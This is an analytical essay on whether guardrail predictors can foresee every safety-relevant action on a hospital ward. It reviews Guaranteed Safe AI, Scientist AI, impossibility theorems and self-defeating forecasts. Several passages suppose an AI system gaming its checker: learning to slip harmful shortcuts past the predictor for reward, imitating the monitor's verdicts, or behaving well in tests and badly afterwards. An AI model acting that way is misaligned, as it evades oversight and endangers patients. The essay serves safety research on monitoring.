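# Can a Black-Box Predictor Foresee Every Safety-Relevant Action of Interacting People and AI Systems?

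## What the predictor is supposed to do, and which safety proposals need it

Several proposals for making advanced AI safe use one system to forecast what another will do and stop it before it causes harm. Proponents favor this design because nobody can yet fully explain a large neural network's behavior from its internal workings, and because a capable AI system acts too fast and too often for people to check each step. But the forecasting system is usually a large neural network too. Its makers can measure how good its forecasts have been so far, but they cannot inspect how it arrives at them. Whether such a system could foresee everything that matters for safety, when people and AI systems constantly react to one another, depends a good deal on what "foresee" and "everything" mean.

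Suppose an AI system helps the staff of a hospital ward by reordering the medication round, drafting notes to nurses, booking scans and editing the electronic chart. A second system, A, reads each of these actions before it takes effect and blocks the ones it expects to harm a patient. The AI system proposes to move a patient's dose of blood thinner from eight in the evening to ten, and to leave a note for the night nurse. This is usually harmless, but if the evening nurse has already given the eight o'clock dose without recording it, and the night nurse trusts the chart, the patient gets two doses. The proposed action is the same in both cases, so to tell them apart, A has to work out what the staff have done and what they will do next.

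The *predictor*, A, forecasts what another system, the *target* B, will do. On the ward, B is the AI system and the staff together. Elsewhere it may be a single AI system or a group of them. A is a *black box* if people can judge it only by its inputs and outputs because they cannot read its inner workings. A *safety-relevant action* is one that changes whether B meets a stated safety requirement, for instance that no patient receives a double dose. A *guardrail* is a component that blocks an action when the forecast risk is above a limit.

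### Four forecasting tasks

A rate is the easiest thing for A to predict. For example, a hospital manager may want to know how many medication errors the AI system will contribute to in a month. A can predict that number accurately without identifying which actions will cause the errors, much as an insurer can predict how many houses will burn without identifying which ones. A is then estimating P(harm) over the mix of actions that normally occur on the ward.

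A guardrail needs more than that. It needs P(harm | *a*, *s*), the probability of harm given this action *a* in this situation *s*, and it blocks the action when that probability is too high. A is given the AI system's proposal, so it doesn't have to predict that part of B's behaviour. It still has to forecast what follows, and on a ward most of that depends on what people do.

Forecasting which action comes next is usually harder still, because the answer is one item from a very large set rather than a yes or no. The night nurse may phone the doctor, give the dose anyway, undo the change in the chart, or do something A has no description for. If all the likely actions lead to the same outcome, A can correctly predict whether harm will occur even when it predicts the wrong action.

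The most demanding task is to foresee every safety-relevant action in every situation that B may ever meet. A single miss is a failure here, whereas a forecast of a rate can tolerate some errors. Suppose A correctly judges 99.9 percent of safety-relevant actions, and its misses are independent. The chance that it misses none of a thousand such actions is 0.999^1000, or about 37 percent, and for five thousand it is below 1 percent. Even these figures assume that future situations resemble the ones used to measure the 99.9 percent.

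### What "verified" leaves open

A predictor is *verified* if someone has shown that it meets a stated standard, by test or by proof, under stated assumptions.

Suppose the hospital tests A by picking 3,000 past actions at random and looking up what happened after each, and finds that A would have let none of the harmful ones through. If the true rate of missed harm per action were *p*, the chance of this result would be (1 − *p*)^3000, which drops below 5 percent once *p* is above roughly 0.1 percent. So the hospital can say, with 95 percent confidence, that A misses a harmful action less than about once in a thousand actions. On a system that handles ten thousand actions a day, this still allows nearly ten missed harms a day. The bound also covers only actions that arise in the same way as the sample did. A new drug or a new version of the AI system brings a *distribution shift*, a difference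 between the situations of the test and those of later use.

Dalrymple (2024) makes a similar criticism of current safety testing in *Safeguarded AI*, the founding thesis of a research programme at the British funding agency ARIA. An evaluation tests a model on a finite set of questions. It can show that a problem exists, but finding none is little evidence about how the model will behave on other prompts or in the many larger programs that users can build it into. Dalrymple would prefer a probabilistic guarantee that covers an infinite family of plausible starting conditions.

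Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, goes further and argues that passing a test is evidence only about that test. Worden's example is a program that passes 120 tests of integer multiplication by looking up each answer in an enormous table of unknown origin. In Worden's view, this gives no reason to trust the program on any other pair of numbers, because the only available theory of it is the table itself, entry by entry. People trust a pocket calculator because engineers have a short theory of how it multiplies, can prove from the theory that it works for any pair of integers, and use tests to check the theory. Worden likens large neural networks to the table, with billions of connection weights as the entries.

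This is too strong as a general claim about testing. If the 120 test cases were a random sample of the sums people actually enter, and all of them passed, we could be 95 percent confident that the failure rate on such sums was below about 2.5 percent, whatever the table looked like. Worden's claim holds when someone needs assurance about every sum, or about sums unlike those in the sample, and the fourth forecasting task requires that kind of assurance.

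A proof can cover cases that nobody has tried, but it is about a mathematical model of the ward, so its conclusion applies to the real ward only as far as the model is accurate. If the model leaves out nurses who record a dose some time after giving it, a patient could get two doses even if the proof has no errors.

### Guaranteed safe AI

The assumption that a model can capture the consequences of an AI system's actions is most explicit in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a position paper co-written by Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and many others. It describes a family of approaches that share three components. The *world model* predicts how a given output from the AI system would affect the world. The *safety specification* formally states which effects are acceptable. The *verifier* uses the world model to check the system's output against the specification and produces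 a quantitative guarantee.

Two of the paper's authors, Nora Ammann and Ben Goldhaber, explain the arrangement in The Cognitive Revolution's *Guaranteed Safe AI*, a podcast interview. Ammann compares it to older ideas of keeping an AI system in a box. Here the box is a gate, and a proposed action gets through only if the verifier finds that the chance of harm is below a threshold. Ammann wants society to choose the threshold and the specification by open debate, and sees that as one of the main attractions of the scheme. The world model sits outside the AI system that it checks. (Much current research uses the same term for something inside: Zou (2026), in *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, introduces world models as an internal representation for the AI system itself.)

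Ammann gives two reasons why testing alone is not enough. An AI system may behave well during testing and badly afterwards, and a powerful system, once in use, is likely to push the world into conditions that no test covered. Both reasons apply to a predictor as much as to its target. If A passed its checks on the ward last year, and the AI system has since changed how the staff work, A is now forecasting behaviour that those checks did not cover.

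Under the third criterion for a guaranteed safe system in the paper's Definition 3.1, the world model should cover all future effects relevant to the safety specification. This is close to the fourth forecasting task but less demanding, because the model has to allow for every relevant effect without having to name the action that will cause it. Engineers call a model that allows for more behaviour than can really occur an *over-approximation*, and whatever they prove about it also holds for the real system. For example, a model of the ward could assume that the night nurse may give any dose in the drug cupboard at any time. It would miss nothing, but it would be nearly useless because hardly any proposed action would pass the safety check.

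How far people can trust the world model depends on how its makers build it, and the paper ranks the options on a scale from 0 to 5.

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions about the world stay implicit in the training data and the code |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of causal models, which people can test by checking whether it gives enough credence to models that scientists have proposed |
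| 3 | One or more probabilistic causal models that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of the laws of physics |
| 5 | None; the guarantee holds across all possible worlds |

The black-box predictor on the ward belongs at level 1. Level 0 cannot meet the definition because it gives the verifier nothing to use. Of the other levels, Ammann says the more rigorous ones support more confidence if someone manages to build them, but may be out of reach for a given problem. The aim is a model that people can audit, which means level 3 or higher. Ammann objects to models that exist only inside a trained network because nobody knows what they contain, so nobody knows how they will behave in unfamiliar conditions.

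The paper also doubts whether a model of human behaviour can be both interpretable and highly accurate. This matters little for a robot arm, but on the ward the hospital must choose between a readable model of its staff, which will be rough and have to allow for a wide range of behaviour, and an accurate one at level 1, whose accuracy it must trust on the basis of tests. Even the rough model may be hard to get. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a post defending the approach, asked for a sketch of how anyone would produce a sound over-approximation of human psychology, and strongly expected that the approach could not handle AI systems able to exploit it.

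In the interview, the host Nathan Labenz raises medicine as a test case. He suggests that the world model for a self-driving car could be Newtonian physics with solid objects moving around. For an AI doctor, the closest equivalent that comes to mind is an expert system, a program that encodes current medical knowledge as explicit rules. That would cover some of what happens inside the patient but not how the nurses interact with each other.

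### The scientific sufficiency hypothesis

*An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, an earlier plan by Dalrymple, who writes online as davidad, relies on models that people can understand. It separates three jobs: learning a model of the world and of what people want, planning with that model, and acting in real time. The plan rests on four hypotheses. The one about prediction, the *scientific sufficiency hypothesis*, holds that it is feasible to train a purely descriptive and predictive world model that specifies enough of the critical dynamics, accurately enough, to bring the world through the period of acute risk from AI. A group of humans must also fully understand the model, in the sense that people understand existing science.

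The word "enough" makes this claim weaker than it may look. The model has to foresee only the dynamics that would determine whether a catastrophe happens, not every action. It also does not have to settle on a single probability for everything, because the plan uses sets of probability distributions and requires a policy to do acceptably under the worst of them. This is a way to handle *Knightian uncertainty*, where there is no good basis for assigning a probability.

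davidad concedes that the hypothesis is speculative, but finds it much more plausible than the main alternative, which is to extract what a black-box system knows after training. davidad also expects that if any of the four hypotheses is false, this will show before deployment, so that the plan ends in a flop and not in a catastrophe. That seems optimistic where people are part of the target. A model that lacks some habit of the night staff can pass every check that its builders run inside it, and the gap may come to light only on the ward.

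In *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, which davidad proofread, Kolly and Segerie write that the hypothesis might require the model to include a large part of all human knowledge. The model could leave out advanced physics, on the argument that a cautious AI system would avoid risky physics experiments, but it would need everything from quantum chemistry upwards, with a separate theory for each scale. They are unsure how much of the biosphere and human civilisation it must simulate. davidad thinks the project would still cost less than the Large Hadron Collider. Kolly and Segerie add that sets of distributions help with dangers that people can name but cannot put odds on, such as a market crash, but not with facts nobody has thought of.

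Some general properties of neural networks can be proved, contrary to Worden's view that nobody can deduce them. According to Kolly and Segerie, the best methods could verify networks of about a hundred neurons in 2017 and of a million in 2022. But proving that A's output stays within certain limits over a range of inputs falls far short of proving that A is right about the nurse.

Dalrymple's later thesis for ARIA has largely replaced this plan, keeping its ambition but applying it to narrower domains. The new design uses a "gatekeeper", a specialised AI that must have a complete model of how an autonomous agent will affect the world in a given application, and must keep that agent within agreed limits. Teams of humans must audit its mathematical models. The programme set out to demonstrate this in at least one narrow domain, and its examples include balancing electricity grids, managing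 supply chains and optimising clinical trials. A power grid is an easier place to start than a hospital ward because most of the relevant dynamics in a grid are physical.

### Scientist AI

Scientist AI is the proposal closest to the predictor on the ward. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes it as an AI that explains the world from observations and does not act in it to imitate or please people. Its world model generates theories to explain data, and its inference machine uses those theories to answer questions. Both include an explicit measure of uncertainty. One of its intended uses is as a guardrail against AI agents.

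*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, a later paper by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, gives more detail about the system, which Bengio's team is building at LawZero. They want it to predict honestly what agents will do without itself being an agent that makes predictions in order to influence what happens. The predictor takes statements in ordinary language and gives each a probability that should approximate the one a consistent reasoner would reach from the data. It is "disinterested" in the sense that it never learns during training what its answers led to in the world, so it has no occasion to develop a preference for some outcomes over others. The paper also offers semi-formal arguments for the predictor's accuracy and the safety of its outputs.

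Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, in *The Scientist AI*, divide the system into a generator, which proposes hypotheses and arguments, and an estimator, which judges them and supplies the probabilities. The training data attribute each claim to its source. The system then learns from a text calling the Earth flat that somebody wrote this, and has to infer the Earth's actual shape. The same treatment would draw the distinction that matters on the ward at ten o'clock, between "the patient has had the dose" and "the chart shows that the patient has had the dose".

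They say the model should capture the causal mechanisms behind everything people observe, "from the motion of particles to human and AI behavior". They want it to serve as a guardrail by answering questions such as "Will taking this action cause harm to humans?" Answering this for one action at a time is the second forecasting task, and the guardrail can do it without listing in advance everything B might do. But it must still answer correctly in situations that nobody has tested, and an action may cause harm through what B does weeks later. If the guardrail is the main protection against a capable AI agent, its task becomes closer to the fourth.

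Scientist AI is partly a black box. Its generator must state causal hypotheses in a form that people can inspect, which Fornasiere and colleagues expect will make hidden goals easier to find. But the estimator, whose output determines whether an action goes ahead, is a trained network. Training the estimator to be disinterested, if it succeeds, removes a motive to mislead but does not supply information about the night staff that was missing from the data. Fornasiere and colleagues say that much of the work remains to be done. To prevent misuse, they would also bar public users from asking the system about the behaviour of agents, such as what an expert chemist would do to synthesise LSD. A guardrail on the ward could not work under that restriction, because nearly all the information it needs is about how agents behave.

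### Why the model has to include people

Worden's paper addresses this last requirement. Worden observes that people usually think of world models as models of the physical world, made up of objects, forces and three-dimensional scenes. Such a model is adequate for predicting that a robot is about to knock over a kettle. But the unforeseen consequences of AI fall on human society at least as much as on the physical world, so a world model that is meant to veto every harmful output must forecast society too. When Worden wrote, the published description of Scientist AI did not say whether its world model included society, and Worden supposed that Bengio intended it to. The scope stated by Fornasiere and colleagues confirms this.

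Worden doubts that the science exists to support such a model. Theories in physics have fairly exact limits. Newtonian mechanics, for example, holds at speeds far below that of light. Within its limits, a physical theory explains a lot of data with few assumptions and, except in cases such as chaotic systems, predicts what will happen and how uncertain the prediction is. Theories of history, psychology or economics have fuzzy limits, and scholars rarely state them as a few concise assumptions or compare them systematically with large amounts of data. Worden suspects that a good theory of human behaviour would probably imply that human behaviour is unpredictable.

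The contrast is slightly overstated, because social scientists do forecast some things well, especially rates. A hospital can estimate next month's medication errors without a deep theory of how nurses behave. Worden's point is stronger for individual cases. One of the paper's examples is a chatbot user. People readily attribute beliefs and feelings to anything that converses with them, so a guardrail would have to forecast what the user will come to think about the system's replies. People are unreliable at guessing each other's thoughts even face to face, and the guardrail will often have less evidence than a person in the room would.

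Worden does see a way to proceed with weak theories. The world model can spread its probabilities widely over what people might do, and the guardrail can account for that spread by letting fewer actions through. On the ward, if A cannot tell whether the night nurse will read a note, it has to treat every rescheduled dose as a possible double dose. It will then block many harmless changes, and staff would notice this within a day.

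## Arguments that no program can predict every program, or a smarter one

Worden's doubts rest on the weakness of the social sciences, so better theories of human behaviour could in principle answer them. Other writers argue for limits that no amount of data or theory would remove. Most of them consider an easier task than the one on the ward, in which the predictor faces a single program and can read its code.

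### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The *halting problem* is to decide, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do this correctly in every case.

Suppose a program H could always correctly determine whether a given program stops on a given input. Someone could then write a program G that reads another program's code and uses H to check whether that program stops when given its own code as input. G loops forever if H outputs "stops", and stops if H outputs "runs forever". When G reads its own code, H's output is wrong either way, so H cannot exist.

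In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended this result to almost every question about what programs do. According to *Rice's theorem*, if some programs have a certain behaviour and others lack it, no method can decide correctly for every program whether it has that behaviour. Causing harm is a behaviour, so the theorem applies to it. The theorem does not cover questions about a program's text, such as whether it is under a hundred lines long, which we can answer by counting.

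Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) applied this to AI in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*. Suppose a program called Harm could always tell whether running a given program on a given input would hurt people. For any program T and input I, we could write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I, sealed off from the outside world, and then carries out a harmful action. The sealed run cannot hurt anyone, so HaltHarm does harm exactly when T stops on I. Applying Harm to HaltHarm would therefore show whether T stops on I, for any T and I. That would solve the halting problem, so Harm cannot exist.

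Alfonseca and colleagues extend this argument to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligent machine can run any program and has at least one way to harm people. They conclude that no single algorithm can contain every such machine. They also accept that an approximate check might make the error rate as small as anyone likes, though never zero.

In *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior*, Jilk (2016) proved a similar result for rules of conduct, without referring to harm. In Jilk's model, an agent takes an action and receives an input in each cycle, and its history is the record of its actions and inputs so far. A standard of behaviour is a set of acceptable histories. It must accept some histories and reject others, and it must always leave the agent at least one acceptable action. An agent meets the standard if its history always stays within the acceptable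 set. Some agents meet the standard and others don't, so by Rice's theorem no program can decide for every agent whether it does. This difficulty arises even when the rules are complete and concern only the agent's own actions, so it does not come from forecasting the outside world.

### Why people can still trust calculators

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in an essay for Open Philanthropy's AI Worldviews Contest, reply that the same reasoning would apply to calculators. For any program, someone could write a second one that behaves like a calculator only if the first halts, so no general method can decide whether an arbitrary program is a calculator. Engineers can still build reliable calculators because they only need to know whether the one they are building works. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, compares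 this to mathematics, where Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every statement.

Jilk also allows that developers may be able to prove by hand that a particular agent meets its standard, and for an agent that never acts the proof is trivial. For an agent that learns, the proof must cover every possible history of inputs, and the developers must redo it each time they change the code.

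Jilk's paper describes an alternative called a "deontological governor", a separate program that compares each proposed action with the standard and allows only acceptable ones. Its makers can verify it once, and it keeps working however much the agent learns. On the ward, a governor could require a pharmacist's signature before anyone moves a dose of blood thinner, but it could not enforce "no patient receives a double dose", because that rule is about consequences. Jilk argues that to enforce such a rule, the developers would need a model of the world that includes the psychology of the people in it, and that no such model is good enough to guarantee anything.

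How well the comparison with calculators applies to an AI system depends on which programs the system can run. A calculator does not run arbitrary programs, and CSER argues that engineers could build an AI that doesn't either, since useful problems seldom require it. A person with pencil and paper could in principle carry out any program, but people mostly act for reasons, which makes them more predictable than the theorem might suggest. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, however, expect highly intelligent systems to be able to simulate any program, and they note that language models with an external memory already can. They think it is up to developers to show how to build a highly intelligent system without that ability. CSER's answer seems sufficient for an AI system that only books scans and reorders a medication round, but it is weaker for the many AI agents that write and run their own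 code.

### What a time limit changes

Real programs don't run forever, because their operators stop them. If a program may run for at most T steps, a checker can find out whether it does anything forbidden by running it in isolation for T steps and watching. This check always gives an answer, and the difficulty is the amount of computation it takes.

The computation required can be enormous. Melo, Máximo and colleagues point out in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) that a neural network with a fixed number of layers always finishes its calculation. If its input is L bits long, someone could in principle check all 2^L possible inputs. But at eight bits per character, even a 40-character note to the night nurse has 2^320 possibilities, or about 10^96, which is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

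A language model might never produce the marker that ends its text, so developers also cap the length of its output. If they put the model in a loop, where it acts, sees the result and acts again, the cap on each output doesn't limit how long the loop runs. Melo and colleagues therefore want a limit on the loop too.

Pérez-Acle (2026) proved in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* that a checker cannot always save time by working out what a program will do from its code instead of running it. The proof uses a program that runs the checker on the program's own code. If the verdict is "permitted", the program performs the forbidden action, and otherwise it does nothing. Any verdict that comes early enough for the program to react is therefore wrong. A checker that is right about every program must spend about the whole time limit on some of them, which makes it no faster than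 a trial run in a sandbox. It also needs roughly as much memory as the programs it judges.

Pérez-Acle built such programs against eight checkers, with time limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The checker that simulated the whole run was right every time. The other seven were wrong every time, including one that simulated half the run and one that searched the code for the forbidden instruction.

A trained classifier that judges code in a moment is a fast checker, so by the theorem there must be programs that it misjudges or declines to judge. The theorem doesn't establish how often it would meet one. When Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, about 1.6 percent of them performed the forbidden action. Among the longest of these, watching the first 8 steps missed 30 percent, and watching 32 steps missed 0.2 percent. Watching 128 steps missed none at any length. Almost all the forbidden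 actions in this sample happened early, so the hard cases are mainly programs that somebody designed to defeat the checker. But AI systems don't write random programs, and a system rewarded for getting its code past A might find the hard cases without anyone intending it.

A program can be easy to understand but hard to predict. Pérez-Acle describes a program that checks each even number from 4 upwards and opens a safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. A programmer can understand it in a minute, but knowing that it never opens the safe would require knowing that Goldbach's conjecture is true, and nobody had proved the conjecture when Pérez-Acle wrote in November 2026. A million-step test found nothing wrong with the program, but no finite test could show that it never opens the safe.

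Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, accepts that a checker can determine whether one fixed, finite system is safe, though this takes great resources. But when systems can rewrite themselves, no algorithm can decide for every such system whether it will still be safe after its next change. A more capable supervisor does not solve this problem, because a supervisor able to audit a general AI would also be a general AI and would need auditing too. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting safety certificate.

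This conclusion is too strong, for the same reason as before. It concerns a method that would work for all self-modifying systems, but developers can restrict what a particular system can change. With Jilk's governor, for example, the agent can rewrite itself freely and its actions will still obey the rules, as long as it cannot tamper with the governor. Jilk adds that writing a rule against every form of tampering may be difficult.

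### Predicting something smarter

*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) argues from intelligence instead of computability. It claims that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions of a system smarter than any human, even if they know its goals. The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions. That person could then make the same decisions, and so would be as smart as the superintelligence. This contradicts the definition of a superintelligence as smarter than any person.

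A related idea is Vinge's Principle, named after the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. In Yampolskiy's wording, a lower intelligence cannot accurately predict all the decisions of a higher one. Chess is the usual example. Anyone who could always predict a champion's next move could play that move and so be as good as the champion. The developers of the chess computer Deep Blue did not know which moves it would choose, but they correctly expected it to play to win.

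The argument is weak where it assumes that anything able to predict a system must be as capable as that system. A patient person with Deep Blue's code and enough paper could work out its next move by hand without being any good at chess, though a single move might take thousands of years. So the assumption holds only if we ignore time, which we can't do with a guardrail. If the predictor A is slower than the system B, each action must wait until the forecast is ready. That delay is dangerous when a dose is due now, though it is acceptable for a scan next week.

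A could also be a copy of B. If both receive the same inputs, and any random choices come out the same way, the copy will do exactly what B will do. This doesn't contradict Yampolskiy's proof, which is about people predicting a superintelligence and doesn't rule out an AI predictor as capable as its target. But a copy isn't enough for a guardrail. The hospital cannot copy its staff, and a copy of B shows that B will move the dose to ten o'clock without showing whether this will hurt the patient. If B has overlooked the evening nurse's unrecorded dose, the copy has overlooked it too.

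Predicting only the result avoids much of this problem. A spectator who could not guess any of a champion's moves might still be confident that the champion will win. Yampolskiy acknowledges this and quotes a description of "Vingean uncertainty", in which people become less sure of a system's exact actions as it gets smarter, but more sure of where those actions will lead. The paper also cites Israeli and Goldenfeld, who studied cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change step by step according to simple rules. They found that the large-scale behaviour of some of these grids is predictable, even though nobody can work out the details faster than by running them.

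Such forecasts are useful for safety only under certain conditions. The spectator knows that the champion wants to win, whereas the goals that an AI system has picked up in training may differ from the ones its developers intended. The spectator also doesn't care how the champion wins. On the ward, A might correctly predict that the medication round will finish on time and still miss the double dose along the way. Yampolskiy notes that most of the many routes to a desirable outcome are unsafe or have side effects. (A system may also take a route that nobody had thought of, which some researchers call cognitive uncontainability.)

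In *Impossibility Results in AI*, a survey of impossibility theorems, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) say that the proof relies on an unstated definition of superhuman intelligence and does not rule out imperfect predictions that are precise enough for the purpose. They ask how much predictability is enough but do not answer.

### Can a system predict its own decisions?

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the argument from computability is too general, so they offer another that applies to a particular system. It concerns deliberation, the weighing of reasons for and against an action or belief.

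1. No intelligent system can predict the results of its own deliberation with certainty.
2. If a safety-prediction algorithm exists for a sufficiently intelligent agent, the agent can use it to predict with certainty those of its deliberations that affect how likely it is to do harm.
3. Therefore no such algorithm exists.

They do not derive premise 1 from anything more basic. They find it intuitive that a thinker must go through the reasons to learn where they lead, because a reason that comes up late may change the outcome. The premise doesn't require free will. An outsider who knew someone's brain in enough detail might predict whether they will choose pasta or ratatouille for dinner, but that prediction would take far more computation than making the choice. They also think the premise applies beyond human minds, since any system that acts for reasons has to weigh them.

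Premise 2 depends on three further claims: (1) a prediction algorithm for an AI system can predict the deliberations that matter for safety, (2) a sufficiently intelligent agent can use any computational mechanism that is sufficiently simpler than itself, and (3) a safety-prediction algorithm has to be simpler than the system it predicts. If all three are true, the agent could use the algorithm to get the answer without deliberating, which contradicts premise 1.

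Premise 1 is doubtful as a claim about every deliberation. Someone who multiplies 37 by 48 by repeated addition can get the same answer from a calculator in a second. Safety also may not depend on what the agent decides. If the AI system on the ward has no access to the drug cupboard, A can be sure the system will not take anything out, however long it deliberates.

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise a more damaging objection to their own argument. Safety may need only a high probability, and people often predict their own decisions with high probability. For example, someone can be fairly sure, without thinking it over, that they won't have ice cream for dinner. If "with certainty" becomes "with high probability", premise 1 is no longer plausible. The two concede that their argument then doesn't apply to predictors that give probabilities. The guardrail on the ward and Scientist AI both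 give probabilities.

They still object that, with so much at stake, a probabilistic method would need provable error margins, and they know of no reliable way to get these for systems likely to be generally intelligent. They also cite Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's 1970 *good regulator theorem*, which they interpret to mean that any system that controls another must have the same structure as the system it controls. A predictor that controlled a powerful AI would then be about as complex as that AI, and could be just as dangerous.

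The demand for error margins is reasonable, since the margin from the hospital's tests applies only under similar conditions. The good regulator theorem provides much weaker support. According to Brcic and Yampolskiy, it covers only optimal regulators, and a good enough regulator need not be optimal. A thermostat, for example, keeps a room comfortable without any model of its air.

There are other ways out. Developers could prevent the AI system from running its own predictor, or from reading its own code. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call this ad hoc, because nobody knows how to build a flexible learner that is incapable of learning one particular thing. But the hospital doesn't need B to be incapable of running A. It can keep A on a separate machine and not give B access. B would still see which of its proposals A blocks, and could gradually learn to imitate A from those verdicts. (An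 agent that learns what A expects of it may also change its mind, which is a problem in its own right.)

A could also be more complex than B. The paper raises the concern that such a predictor would itself be a general intelligence and would need its own predictor. Bengio and colleagues hope to avoid a similar problem by training a predictor that has no stake in what happens. Whether or not they succeed, a complex predictor needs the same supervision as an agent only if it can pursue its own aims.

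A related limit, described in *Dual Computational Horizons* (Ganguly, 2025), is that an algorithmic agent has no universal way to verify how far ahead it can predict. Operators therefore can't always rely on a guardrail's own estimate of when its forecasts stop being trustworthy, and they need outside evidence.

### Does intelligence make a system less predictable?

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suspect that the self-prediction argument is one case of a general trade-off between intelligence and predictability. A later version of this idea uses *reinforcement learning*, in which a system learns from rewards. The system has a policy π, a rule for choosing its action in each situation *s*, and it looks for the policy with the highest value:

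v_π(s) = E[R + γ v_π(S′)]

Here R is the next reward, S′ is the situation that follows, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. E is the expected value, which the system calculates from its model of its surroundings. A more intelligent system has a better model. According to this argument, a predictor has to reproduce that model to predict the system's actions, but a less intelligent predictor has a worse model by definition. Prediction would therefore get harder as the target becomes more intelligent, and eventually become impossible.

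The usual objection is that a simpler predictor might compensate for its weaker model by running faster. Defenders of the argument reply that training also pushes intelligent systems to be fast and efficient, and that neural networks are already much faster than people. The comparison with people is irrelevant when the predictor is also a neural network.

A better objection is that intelligence sometimes makes behaviour easier to predict. A good navigator takes the shortest route, which anyone with a map can find, while a poor one may take any route. As B improves, its choices come closer to the best ones available, so B becomes easier to predict if A can work out what those are. The argument that A cannot predict a smarter B is strongest in complicated situations where A cannot find the best action itself, and a powerful AI system would meet many of those.

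### A predictor for one known target

Suppose the hospital builds A for a single AI system and has that system's complete code. As in the reply about calculators, the halting problem is then irrelevant, but only if the hospital also limits what the system can run. The proof by Alfonseca and colleagues needs only one fixed program, HaltHarm, whose inputs vary. If the AI system will run any script that staff or other software give it, without a time limit, no predictor can be right about every script, even with the system's complete code. If the system can only reorder rounds, draft notes, book scans and edit charts, each within a time limit, the impossibility result no longer applies. A fast predictor that is always right about that system might then exist, though nothing guarantees that the hospital could find or recognise it.

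Yampolskiy's argument gives good reason to doubt that a much weaker predictor could name every action of a smarter target in advance. It does not count against a predictor as capable as B, or one that forecasts only whether an action will cause harm. If its premises are true, the self-prediction argument rules out a simple predictor that is certain of its answers and that B can run, but the hospital does not need such a predictor.

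The proofs about programs also leave out most of what makes prediction on the ward difficult. In Pérez-Acle's setting, the gatekeeper has the entire program, an exact definition of the forbidden action and unlimited time. The only obstacle is that no method of computing the answer works for every program. On the ward, A has no code for the evening nurse, and no amount of computing time would reveal a dose that the nurse gave and never wrote down.

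## Predictions that change the behaviour they predict

Even if A knew about the unrecorded dose and everything else on the ward at ten o'clock, it would still have to allow for the effects of its own forecast. That forecast determines whether A blocks the change to the blood thinner, and either decision can affect what happens next. If A blocks the change, the AI system may propose half past nine instead, or a nurse who was expecting the change may phone the doctor. If A allows it, a night nurse who knows that a guardrail checks every change may trust the new time and not ask the evening nurse about it, although asking would have prevented the double dose.

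Social scientists call a forecast *self-defeating* if making it prevents it from coming true, and *self-fulfilling* if making it causes it to come true. Scriven (1965) points out in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* that this can happen even if nobody announces the forecast. In one of the paper's examples, an insurance agent looks at a driver's record and refuses to insure the car. The driver realises that the agent expects another accident, and may avoid one by driving more carefully. A guardrail is in the insurance agent's position, because B can infer from every refusal that A expects harm.

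### An agent that defies the forecast

Scriven's main argument concerns an agent that wants to prove the predictor wrong. Such an agent is *contrapredictive* if surprising the predictor is worth more to it than the difference between its best and worst options, as is common in card games and in war. Suppose the agent also knows all the information the predictor uses and has time to work out what it implies. If that information implied that the agent would choose a certain option, the agent would work this out and choose another. So the information implies either a false forecast or none.

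Keeping the prediction secret doesn't help, because the agent works it out by repeating the predictor's calculation. The predictor can succeed only if it knows more than the agent realises. A bystander who hears the predictor name one of two options might do better, because the agent will presumably take the other. But this fails too if the agent knows what the bystander knows and would rather surprise the bystander than the predictor.

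Even a device without free will or spite can falsify a forecast of its own behaviour. Dorst, in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, describes one with a red light and a green light. When someone feeds it a forecast of which light it will turn on, it turns on the other one. If the laws of nature are deterministic, a predictor that knows them and the state of the world should be able to forecast everything, yet it cannot give this device a correct forecast. Philosophers call this puzzle the *paradox of predictability*. Dorst notes that the device can be built to tolerate small errors, for example with a lever that works anywhere within a certain range, so imprecise measurement doesn't explain the failure.

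The AI system on the ward has no reason to try to make A wrong, but training rewards could have a similar effect. If its developers reward it for finishing the medication round early, the only harmful shortcuts that earn the reward are the ones A fails to block.

### Who finishes calculating first

In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), Lewis and Richardson argue that the argument about the defiant agent assumes, without stating it, that the predictor and the agent can both finish their calculations. The predictor has to work out what the agent will do, including the agent's attempt to copy the predictor, and the agent has to copy the predictor's whole calculation. How much calculation each needs therefore depends on how much the other does. Lewis and Richardson call this assumption the Compatibility Premise and see no reason to accept it.

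Suppose the agent can calculate for an hour before it has to choose. A predictor with enough computing power can finish simulating that hour of calculation. The agent cannot reproduce the predictor's longer calculation in time, so it never learns the forecast and cannot defy it. If the agent gets more time, the same predictor may no longer be able to finish. So every predictor may have some agent that defeats it, but it doesn't follow that a single agent defeats every predictor. Giving the agent unlimited time doesn't show that such an agent exists, because the predictor could also have unlimited time, and then both might calculate forever.

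The same problem affects an agent that runs its own safety predictor, as Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine. To forecast that agent's actions by simulation, the predictor would have to simulate itself simulating the agent, and so on without end.

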